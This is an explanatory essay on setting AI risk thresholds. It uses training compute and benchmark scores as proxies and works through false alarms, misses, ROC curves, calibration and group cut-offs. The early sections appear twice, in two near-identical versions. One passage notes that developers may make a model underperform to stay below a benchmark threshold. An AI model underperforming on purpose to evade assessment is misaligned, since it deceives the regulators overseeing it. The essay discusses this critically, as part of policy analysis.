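# Setting risk thresholds when the proxy both flags harmless systems and misses dangerous ones

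## How one cut-off on one measure makes two kinds of error

A risk threshold is a value on a measurable scale at which a regulator or company begins to treat a system as possibly dangerous. Doctors set thresholds on blood tests, security agencies set them on lie detectors, and since 2023 lawmakers have set them on artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

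Both laws count training compute, the total number of operations computers carry out while a model learns from its data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one A100, a chip many AI developers used at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the European line. The paper puts the price of the computing at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

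Training compute appeals to lawmakers mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. Compute is also related to risk, because more compute tends to make a model better at predicting its data, better prediction tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and *Recital 111* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, describes it only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

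The usual alternative to compute is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that a model gets right. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining several benchmark scores into one weighted number and setting the threshold at a reference model's score, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. A benchmark score is a closer proxy for capability than compute is, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and a developer can try to stay under the threshold by making the model underperform.

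Compute and benchmark scores are proxies, meaning measurable quantities used in place of danger, which nobody can observe directly. The rule flags any system whose proxy value is above the cut-off, or threshold.

### A population of 1,000 models

Nobody knows how many of the world's AI models are dangerous, so the arithmetic here uses an invented population of 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. This sharp split is a simplification, because danger comes in degrees. The share of dangerous models, here 2 percent, is the base rate.

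Suppose a regulator sets a cut-off on training compute and flags every model above it. Call this cut-off signal A. It flags 14 of the 20 dangerous models, so its sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it flags, is 0.70. The other six are misses. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless models. These are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless models it flags, is 0.10. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 0.90, which is the share of harmless models it doesn't flag (882 of 980). The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) uses "power", "recall" and "true positive rate" for sensitivity, and "size", "type I error" and "false positive rate" for the false-alarm rate.

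Signal A raises 112 flags, and only 14 of them, or one in eight, are correct. Its false-alarm rate of 0.10 means that it flags a tenth of the harmless models, not that a tenth of its flags are wrong. Because there are 49 harmless models for every dangerous one, that tenth accounts for most of the flags.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is from a dangerous system than from a harmless one. For a flag from signal A, it is 0.70 divided by 0.10, or 7. Before anyone looks at the compute figure, the odds that a model is dangerous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by 7, to 1 to 7, which is the same one-in-eight probability as before. Staying under the line has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 divided by 0.90, or one third, which lowers the odds to 1 to 147. An unflagged model is therefore about a third as likely to be dangerous as an unexamined one, which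 is a smaller reduction than the word "passed" suggests.

The same signal can look excellent in one population and poor in another because the base rate, the share of systems that are dangerous, differs. If 500 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, signal A would raise 350 correct flags and 50 false ones, so seven flags in eight would be right. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of lie-detector tests for the US government, gives an example using a test of moderate accuracy with a cut-off that catches half of the liars. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 81 percent of those who fail the test are lying. Among employees of whom one in 1,000 is a serious security risk, the figure is 0.4 percent. The review finds that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per correct flag far more than the test's accuracy or cut-off does. A regulator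 can change the base rate only by choosing which systems to screen.

### Moving the line

Most of the argument about compute rules has been about where regulators should set the cut-off. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends raising the European threshold to 10^26, arguing that the present one captures too many models that probably pose no systemic risk. It also gives a reason to lower the threshold, which is that developers need less compute to reach the same capability as algorithms improve. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, argues both that harmless models carry duties meant for dangerous ones and that some risky models escape those duties.

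The invented population shows why moving the cut-off cannot fix both errors, flagging harmless systems and missing dangerous ones. Here is signal A beside a higher and a lower cut-off on the same compute scale.

| Compute line | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.40 | 0.03 | 12 | 29 | 8 of 37 |
| Signal A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 6 | 98 | 14 of 112 |
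| Lower | 0.85 | 0.30 | 3 | 294 | 17 of 311 |

Raising the line from signal A removes about 69 false alarms but doubles the misses, while lowering it halves the misses but triples the false alarms. About 75 models lie between signal A and the higher line, six of them dangerous and 69 harmless, and a rule based only on compute cannot tell them apart. Drawing the line through the middle of this band would stop flagging some of the dangerous models along with some of the harmless ones.

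The National Research Council's review of lie detectors illustrates the same trade-off with a hypothetical 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence on polygraphs supports. One cut-off would flag eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the cut-off for failing would reduce the false alarms to 39 but miss eight spies. The Council called this "an unacceptable choice" and concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. It explains that when accuracy is fixed, the only way to reduce one kind of error is to move the threshold, which always increases the other.

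This condition, in which a proxy yields many false alarms and many misses at every usable cut-off, is called two-sided error. The definition says "usable" because a rule that flags every model has no misses, and one that flags none has no false alarms. Flagging no models even makes the fewest mistakes in the invented population, 20 against 104 for signal A, which is a good reason not to judge a rule by its total number of mistakes. Judging a rule requires deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, based on an argument about the consequences of each.

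The standard way to show this trade-off is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Each possible compute cut-off is a point on the curve. In the invented case, the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is too high for any model to reach. It climbs steeply to the higher cut-off, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 0.40, and less steeply to signal A, at 0.10 and 0.70. It then flattens, reaching the lower cut-off at 0.30 and 0.85, and runs nearly flat to the top right corner, where the rule flags every model. A perfect proxy's curve would go straight up the left edge and along the top, while a worthless proxy's would follow the diagonal, the same result a regulator would get by flagging models at random.

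The steepness of the curve gives the rate of exchange between the two errors:

- The first eight dangerous models cost fewer than four false alarms each.
- Going down to signal A catches six more, at about 11 false alarms each.
- The three after that cost 65 each.
- The last three would cost about 229 each.

Every cut-off therefore has its own price for one more catch, and the price rises as the line comes down.

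No formula based on compute alone can avoid this trade-off. Hardt and Recht prove a classic result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that for any ceiling on the false-alarm rate, the most sensitive rule based on a given measurement flags a system when the likelihood ratio of its measured value exceeds some fixed number. If dangerous models become steadily more common relative to harmless ones as compute rises, a single compute cut-off is already that rule. If they don't, for instance because the largest models are also the best guarded, some other rule on compute would do better, but it would have its own trade-off curve. To raise the whole curve, the regulator must measure something else as well.

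### Calibration and discrimination

A proxy can discriminate poorly or be poorly calibrated, and people who are unhappy with a threshold often call it miscalibrated, which tends to blur these two faults. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish them for medical risk scores in *Calibration*. A score discriminates well if patients who go on to have the disease get higher scores than patients who don't. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about ten in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10 percent should fall ill.

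Researchers tested two British scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million patients. They ranked patients about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. But NICE Framingham overstated the risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a stated risk of 20 percent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many.

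Training compute is a count of operations, not a probability, so strictly speaking it can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. In a looser sense, a compute cut-off is miscalibrated if the models above it are dangerous more or less often than the rule-maker supposed. A legislator who set signal A's cut-off believing that half the flagged models would be dangerous has made this mistake, because the true share is one in eight. Moving the cut-off can correct this mistake but not two-sided error, which comes from the order in which compute ranks the models. That order stays the same wherever the cut-off is set.

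One can check this by replacing each model's compute figure in the invented population with the true frequency of danger in its band, so that every stated risk is perfectly calibrated. Models above the higher line then have a stated risk of about 21 percent, those between that line and signal A 8 percent, the next band 1.5 percent and the lowest 0.4 percent. A regulator who flags every model at 8 percent or more flags exactly the same models as signal A, with the same six misses and 98 false alarms.

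A model can be miscalibrated in both directions at once. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model fitted too closely to its original data gives predictions that are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. If one formula corrects all the predictions by pulling them toward the middle, everybody stays in the same order. A single cut-off still divides the list at one place, which may be too high or too low but not both. A correction that differs between kinds of system can change the order because it uses a second piece of information, the kind of system.

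### What a flag sets off

How much a false alarm matters depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag from signal A leads to a technical evaluation, 98 developers of harmless models spend time and money on tests and, if the tests are accurate, can then release their models. If the flag itself blocks release, the same 98 models stay off the market without further inquiry, even though seven in eight flags are wrong.

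Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on this difference. They argue that compute should serve as an "initial filter" that brings a model to the regulator's attention, and that closer tests of the model's capabilities should decide which safety measures it needs. They would allow some precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Their general rule is that cruder metrics should trigger less burdensome and more reversible consequences. I find no clear example of either type in current law. California requires developers whose models cross its threshold to publish and report information, while European law requires developers of flagged models to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

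## How one cut-off on one measure makes two kinds of error

A risk threshold is a value on a measurable scale at which a regulator or a company begins to treat a system as possibly dangerous. Doctors set such thresholds for blood tests, security agencies set them for lie detectors, and since 2023 governments have set them for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

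Both laws count training compute, the total number of operations computers carry out while a model learns from its data. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one A100, a chip AI developers have used widely, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A single A100 would therefore need roughly a thousand years to reach the European threshold. They estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

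Training compute appeals to lawmakers mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. Compute is also loosely related to risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting its data, better prediction tends to make it more capable, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and the European law's *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk) describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

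The usual alternative to compute is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that a model gets right. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining scores from several benchmarks into one weighted number and setting the threshold at the score of a reference model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. Such a score is a more direct measure of capability than compute is. But nobody can measure it until the model exists, and a developer who wants to stay under the threshold can try to make the model underperform.

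Compute and benchmark scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for danger because nobody can observe it directly. The rule flags a system when its proxy value is above the cut-off, or threshold.

### A population of 1,000 models

Nobody knows how many of the world's AI models are dangerous, so the arithmetic here uses an invented population of 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. This split is a simplification, since danger comes in degrees. The share of dangerous models, here 2 percent, is the base rate.

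Suppose a regulator sets a cut-off on training compute and flags every model above it. Call this cut-off signal A. It flags 14 of the 20 dangerous models, so its sensitivity, the share of dangerous systems that it flags, is 0.70. The other six are misses. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless models. These are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless systems that it flags, is 0.10. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 0.90, which is the share of harmless models that it rightly leaves alone (882 of 980). *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives "power", "recall" and "true positive rate" as other names for sensitivity, and "size", "type I error" and "false positive rate" for the false-alarm rate.

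Signal A flags 112 models, but only 14 of them, or one in eight, are dangerous. Its false-alarm rate of 0.10 is the share of harmless models it flags, not the share of its flags that are wrong. Because there are 49 harmless models for every dangerous one, even that rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is from a dangerous system than from a harmless one. For a flag from signal A, it is 0.70 divided by 0.10, or 7. Before anyone looks at the compute figure, the odds that a model is dangerous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by 7 and raises them to 1 to 7, the same one-in-eight chance as before. A result under the line has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 divided by 0.90, or one third, so an unflagged model's odds of being dangerous are 1 to 147, only a third of those for an unexamined model.

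The same signal can work well in one population and poorly in another, because its results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of systems that are dangerous. If 500 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, signal A would raise 350 correct flags and 50 false ones, so seven flags in eight would be right. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests and their use in US security screening, makes a similar comparison. It considers a test of moderate accuracy with a cut-off that catches half of the liars. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 81 percent of those who fail the test are lying. Among employees of whom one in 1,000 is lying about a serious security matter, the figure is 0.4 percent. The number of false alarms per correct flag depends on the test's accuracy, the cut-off and the base rate, and the review found that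 the base rate matters by far the most. A regulator can change the base rate only by changing which systems it screens.

### Moving the line

Much of the argument about compute rules has been about where to put the cut-off. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the European cut-off to 10^26 because they think the present one would capture too many models, some of which probably pose no systemic risk. They also give a reason to lower it, which is that developers get the same capability from less compute as algorithms improve. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, warns of both errors, with developers of harmless models carrying duties that make sense only for dangerous ones while some risky models escape.

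The invented population shows why changing the cut-off cannot reduce both kinds of error. The comparison below puts signal A beside a higher and a lower cut-off on the same compute scale.

| Compute line | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.40 | 0.03 | 12 | 29 | 8 of 37 |
| Signal A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 6 | 98 | 14 of 112 |
| Lower | 0.85 | 0.30 | 3 | 294 | 17 of 311 |

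Raising the line above signal A removes 69 false alarms but doubles the misses, because about 75 models lie between the two lines, six of them dangerous and 69 harmless. The regulator can't separate the six from the rest by moving a line on compute. A line in the middle of that range would still miss some of the six and would remove only some of the 69 false alarms. Lowering the line below signal A halves the misses but triples the false alarms.

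The lie-detector review shows the same trade-off in a larger hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, who take a test more accurate than the evidence on polygraphs supports. One cut-off would flag eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees. A higher one would flag only 39 loyal employees but miss eight of the ten spies. The National Research Council called this "an unacceptable choice" and judged the test too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. If a test's accuracy is fixed, the only way to reduce one kind of error is to move the threshold, which increases the other.

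A proxy has two-sided error when it yields many false alarms and many misses at every usable cut-off. The definition is limited to usable cut-offs because a rule can always eliminate misses by flagging every model, or false alarms by flagging none. In the invented population, flagging none makes the fewest mistakes, 20 against 104 for signal A, but all of them are misses. This is a good reason not to judge a rule by its total number of mistakes. Judging it requires deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that takes an argument about the consequences of each.

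The standard way to show this trade-off is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with a point for every possible line on the compute scale. In the invented case, the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the line is so high that no model reaches it. It climbs steeply to the higher line, at a false-alarm rate of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 0.40, and less steeply to signal A, at 0.10 and 0.70. It then flattens, reaching only 0.85 sensitivity at the lower line, where the false-alarm rate is 0.30. From there it runs nearly flat to the top right corner, where the rule flags every model. The curve for a perfect proxy would go straight up the left edge and along the top, while a worthless proxy would do no better than flagging models at random, which gives the diagonal.

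The steepness of the curve shows how many false alarms are added for each extra dangerous model caught. Catching the first eight dangerous models adds fewer than four false alarms per model. Signal A catches six more, with about 11 false alarms for each, and the lower line catches another three, with 65 for each. Catching the last three would add about 229 false alarms per model.

No formula can avoid this trade-off while compute is its only input. Hardt and Recht prove a classic result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For any ceiling on the false-alarm rate, the most sensitive rule based on a given measurement flags a system when the likelihood ratio of its measured value exceeds a fixed number. If dangerous models become steadily more common relative to harmless ones as compute rises, a simple compute cut-off is already that rule. If they don't, perhaps because the developers of the largest models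 also guard them best, another rule based on compute would do better, but it would still trade missed dangers against false alarms. To improve the best attainable trade-off, the regulator must measure something besides compute.

### Calibration and discrimination

People who are unhappy with a threshold often call it miscalibrated. The word has a precise meaning in statistics, but people also use it loosely for two different faults. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish discrimination from calibration in medical risk scores. A score discriminates well if patients who go on to have the disease get higher scores than patients who don't. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens; for example, about 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10 percent fall ill.

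Two risk scores can rank patients about equally well and still flag very different numbers of them. Researchers tested two scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. A common measure of discrimination, or how well a score ranks patients, is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so a coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The result was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overstated the risk. If treatment started at a stated risk of 20 percent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

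Training compute is a count of operations, not a probability, so strictly it can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. In a looser sense, a compute cut-off is miscalibrated if it is set at the wrong level, so that the models above it are dangerous more or less often than the rule-maker supposed. A legislator who set signal A's cut-off believing that half the flagged models would be dangerous has made this mistake, since the true share is one in eight. Moving the cut-off can correct this mistake, but it cannot change the order in which compute ranks the models, which is the source of two-sided error.

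We can check this with perfectly calibrated risk estimates, by replacing each model's compute figure in the invented population with the true frequency of danger in its band. Models above the higher line then have a stated risk of a little over 21 percent, those between it and signal A 8 percent, those in the next band 1.5 percent and those in the lowest 0.4 percent. These probabilities are all correct, but a regulator who flags the top two bands still flags exactly the same models as signal A, with the same six misses and 98 false alarms.

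Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model that fits its original data too closely gives predictions that are too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. But if one formula corrects all the predictions by pulling them toward the middle, everybody stays in the same order. A single cut-off still divides the list at one place, which may be too high or too low, but not both. A correction that differs between kinds of system can change the order, but only because it uses the kind of system as a second piece of information.

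### What a flag sets off

How much a false alarm matters depends on what a flag leads to. Signal A flags 98 harmless models, which are seven in eight of all the models it flags. If a flag leads to a technical evaluation, the developers of those 98 models spend time and money on tests, and if the tests are good, the models are still released. If the flag itself blocks release, the same models stay off the market with no further inquiry.

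Heim and Koessler build their case for compute thresholds on this difference. They argue that compute should serve as an "initial filter" to bring models to the regulator's attention, and that closer tests of a model's capabilities should determine which safety measures it needs. They would allow some precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. In general, they think cruder metrics should trigger consequences that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Actual laws mix filtering with safety requirements. California's threshold mainly triggers duties to publish and report, while the European threshold triggers both evaluation and a duty to reduce risks.

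The National Research Council came to a similar view in its review of lie detectors. Doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with, and no such test existed for spies. The Council therefore advised agencies, if they used the polygraph for screening at all, to treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation and never as a ground for action against the employee. That helps with false alarms but not with misses, since the six dangerous models below signal A's cut-off would never be investigated. The Council also warned that officials who trust a screen too much may relax the other checks that protect them against the people it fails to catch.

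## Finding out why the measure fails in both directions

Signal A misses six dangerous models and flags 98 harmless ones. A proxy can fail in both directions because it is noisy, because it combines groups in which the same score corresponds to different levels of danger, because danger does not rise steadily with the score, or because the measurement is faulty. The right repair depends on the cause, but any of these causes could produce signal A's exact totals.

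| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Errors cluster near the cut-off, share no other feature, and change when someone measures again | Add a second signal |
| Hidden groups | Misses come mostly from one kind of system and false alarms from another | Set a cut-off for each group |
| A relation that does not rise steadily | Somewhere along the scale, the share of dangerous systems falls as the proxy rises | Change the proxy |
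| Faulty measurement | A more careful measurement shifts the value in a predictable direction | Fix the test |

To look for these signs, a regulator needs a sample of systems that experts have examined closely. The sample has to include systems below the cut-off, because the dangerous systems that the measure misses are there.

Noise is easiest to see in a benchmark. Suppose a test has 100 questions, drawn at random from a large pool, and the cut-off is a score of 60. A model that could answer 65 percent of the whole pool will score below 60 on about one test in eight because of the questions drawn. A model that could answer 55 percent will score above 60 about as often. With 400 questions, each of these errors happens on fewer than one test in 50.

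Training compute has little noise of this kind, since counting the operations again gives roughly the same total. But two models with the same compute can differ in capability because one developer had better data or a better training method. These differences look random to a regulator who sees only compute. Counting compute more carefully does not remove the errors they cause, but adding a second signal can, if it errs on different models.

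If risk does not rise steadily with the proxy, the problem is harder to spot, because the totals can hide it completely. In the invented population, 37 models lie above the higher compute line and 75 lie between that line and signal A. Suppose the developers of the 37 largest models guarded them so well that only one was dangerous, while 13 of the 75 were. Signal A would still catch 14 dangerous models and raise 98 false alarms. But the share of dangerous models would fall from 17 percent in the lower band to 3 percent in the upper one, and a regulator who raised the line to reduce false alarms would miss 13 of the 14 dangerous models. Flagging only the lower band would remove 36 false alarms and miss just one more dangerous model, but it would exempt the largest models because of safeguards that nobody had checked. The better remedy is a proxy that takes the safeguards into account. Hooker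 (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the simplest case: two models have equal training compute but only one has had safety training, and a compute threshold treats them as equally risky.

### Why rescaling the proxy cannot help

Recalibrating the score behind a badly performing threshold, for instance by converting compute into an estimated probability of danger, leaves the errors unchanged if the systems stay in the same order. The earlier example with four bands of compute showed this for signal A, and the general proof is short.

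Let x be a system's value on the old proxy and g(x) its value on the new one, where g is any strictly increasing function. If one system has a higher x than another, it also has a higher g(x).

1. Take any cut-off c on the old proxy. The rule flags every system with x greater than c.
2. Put the cut-off on the new proxy at g(c). Because g keeps the order, g(x) is greater than g(c) exactly when x is greater than c. The new rule therefore flags the same systems as the old one.
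3. If two rules flag the same systems, they have the same sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate. Every point on the old ROC curve is therefore also on the new one.
4. Now take any cut-off on the new proxy. Every system it flags has a higher x than every system it leaves alone. An old cut-off at the highest x among the unflagged systems therefore flags the same set. (If there are no unflagged systems, any old cut-off below the lowest x will do.) So every point on the new curve is also on the old one, and the two curves are identical.

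Taking logarithms, which turns 10^25 into 25, is a conversion of this kind. So is any recalibration that always gives a higher compute figure a higher probability. If a conversion gives several compute figures the same probability, as the four bands did, the cut-offs between those figures disappear, so the curve loses some points and gains none.

The proof also helps in judging Hooker's proposal to replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically to capture the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. Converting a measure to percentiles only rescales it. If regulators ranked models by compute alone, switching to percentiles would keep the number of flags steady from year to year but would not change the trade-off between misses and false alarms within any one year. Improving that trade-off would require changing the order of the models.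 The other measures in the index could do this, as could ranking models only against others of their kind.

### A separate line for biological models

The best-known attempt at group cut-offs in AI law is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the US government has since revoked. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models in general and, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes, 10^23 for models using biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The biological threshold is lower because specialised biological tools need much less computing than general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler put the difference at about a factor of 100.

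The invented population can show how a second line might help. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 models are biological, four of these are dangerous, and none is large enough to reach signal A's line. Four of signal A's six misses are then biological models, which is the sign of a hidden group. Suppose the regulator keeps signal A for the other 900 models and adds a lower line for the biological ones, which flags three of the four dangerous biological models and 24 of the 96 harmless ones.

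| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Signal A for every model | 14 of 20 | 98 |
| Signal A, with a lower line for biology | 17 of 20 | 122 |
| Lower line for every model | 17 of 20 | 294 |

The two-line rule catches as many dangerous models as the lower line does, with 172 fewer false alarms, which no single cut-off on compute could do. It adds eight false alarms for each extra dangerous model it catches, compared with 65 when the regulator lowers the line for everyone.

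The gain depends on the assumption that compute tracks danger among biological models. If it didn't, a line that flagged a quarter of the harmless models would on average flag a quarter of the dangerous ones too, and the regulator would catch one dangerous model for every 24 false alarms. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute line for biology makes sense. Researchers have not firmly established how the abilities of specialised biological tools grow with compute, and data quality matters more for these tools than for general-purpose models. The tools are also cheap to train, so a low line would cover many developers.

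Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the actual threshold by a factor of six, and that many others came within a factor of ten, without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. If that judgment is right, xTrimoPGLM was a false alarm and the others were close to becoming false alarms.

The lower line could also miss relevant models, because it covered only those trained primarily on biological data. A model with less than half such data was subject to the general line of 10^26 instead. Hooker names two models that can work with biological sequences but would probably have escaped the lower line: Galactica-120B and a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama adapted to proteins. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) A cut-off for one group of models therefore needs a definition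 of the group as well as a number, and the definition can also miss dangerous models and flag harmless ones. Regulators must also keep every such number up to date.

Coding and multilingual models, like biology models, are candidates for separate compute thresholds. Hooker points out that coding models typically need less compute than other language models, while multilingual models need more because the languages compete for the same capacity. A single threshold is therefore too high for coding models and too low for multilingual ones.

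### What training compute gets wrong

Much of the evidence that compute misses capable models comes from comparisons of small models with large ones. Hooker notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Between 2022 and 2024, the best score on a public leaderboard among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent. These comparisons tend to overstate how far compute misleads because they are based on size, and a developer can increase a small model's training compute by training it for longer on more data. They still show that ranking models by compute is unreliable, since a compute threshold set between Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B would flag the weaker model and pass the stronger one.

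Several techniques let a developer get more capability from a small training run. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, so it gains abilities that the large model's developer has already used compute to produce. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training.

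How much of this is missed depends on what the rule counts. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but does not clearly include training the larger model that produced the data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because developers fine-tune models constantly and remeasuring each version would be impractical. A rule-maker can fix some of these misses by defining the measurement better, but this makes the rule more complicated.

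Computation that a model uses while answering is a harder problem. A model can perform better without further training by reasoning at length, or by producing many answers and picking the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in answering compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual answering compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It would be under the European line but perform like models far above the American one.

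Heim and Koessler expected much smaller gains. They estimated that everything done after the main training run improves a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and they thought such methods were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They suggested that regulators could lower the threshold by a factor of about ten as a safety margin, which would cover much of the gain they expected but very little of the thousandfold gain in Ord's example.

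Ord's figure is newer and, unlike Heim and Koessler's, takes account of reasoning models, but it has restrictions. The extra computation helps most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help. When Ord wrote, methods were already able to use more computation before reaching a plateau. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

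Better counting can't fully fix this, because answering compute depends on the user. The same model may be harmless when it answers in a second and dangerous when somebody pays for a week of computation. Ord points out that a threshold including answering compute would have to sort uses of models rather than models themselves, which is much harder to administer. He thinks one possible fix is a lower training-compute threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, which would be another group cut-off.

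There is less evidence on false alarms, partly because showing that a large model is harmless takes more work than showing that a small one is capable. The obvious candidates are large models that perform poorly for their size, such as Falcon 180B, and narrow models, such as xTrimoPGLM. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models the rules will capture, with median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. This growth does not prove that false alarms will increase, since the additional models may be dangerous too, but regulators will have to examine many more models to find out.

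### A test of the low end of the scale

If small models can be dangerous, one option is to lower the compute threshold until it covers them. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) tests a version of this idea, using the computing power people need to run models rather than to train them.

Puri first measured how quickly models have been shrinking, using data on more than 5,000 freely downloadable models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Each model's score was its average on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given score and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes, meaning that three quarters of them were larger. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell significantly for the other four scores Puri tracked, which ranged from 30 to 50 percent.

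The second part of the study simulated four harmful campaigns, each modelled on a real case. They were fraudulent emails to a company's employees, a network of automated accounts posting about Brexit, phone fraud with a cloned voice, and the mass production of fake nude images. Puri broke each campaign into steps, such as writing one post or generating one image, and measured what each step requires on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. The simulations then varied the size of the campaign and of the model, up to 30 billion parameters. The Brexit campaign, for example, ranged from 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough to run the most demanding version of any of the four campaigns.

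Puri then estimated the computing needed for five ordinary workloads and found that each needed more than the harmful campaigns did. The workloads ranged from transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre, at 10^13 to 10^14 operations, to training a recommendation engine, at 10^18 to 10^19. The other three, which fell in between, were screening a company's email for fraud, recognising objects for a self-driving car, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins.

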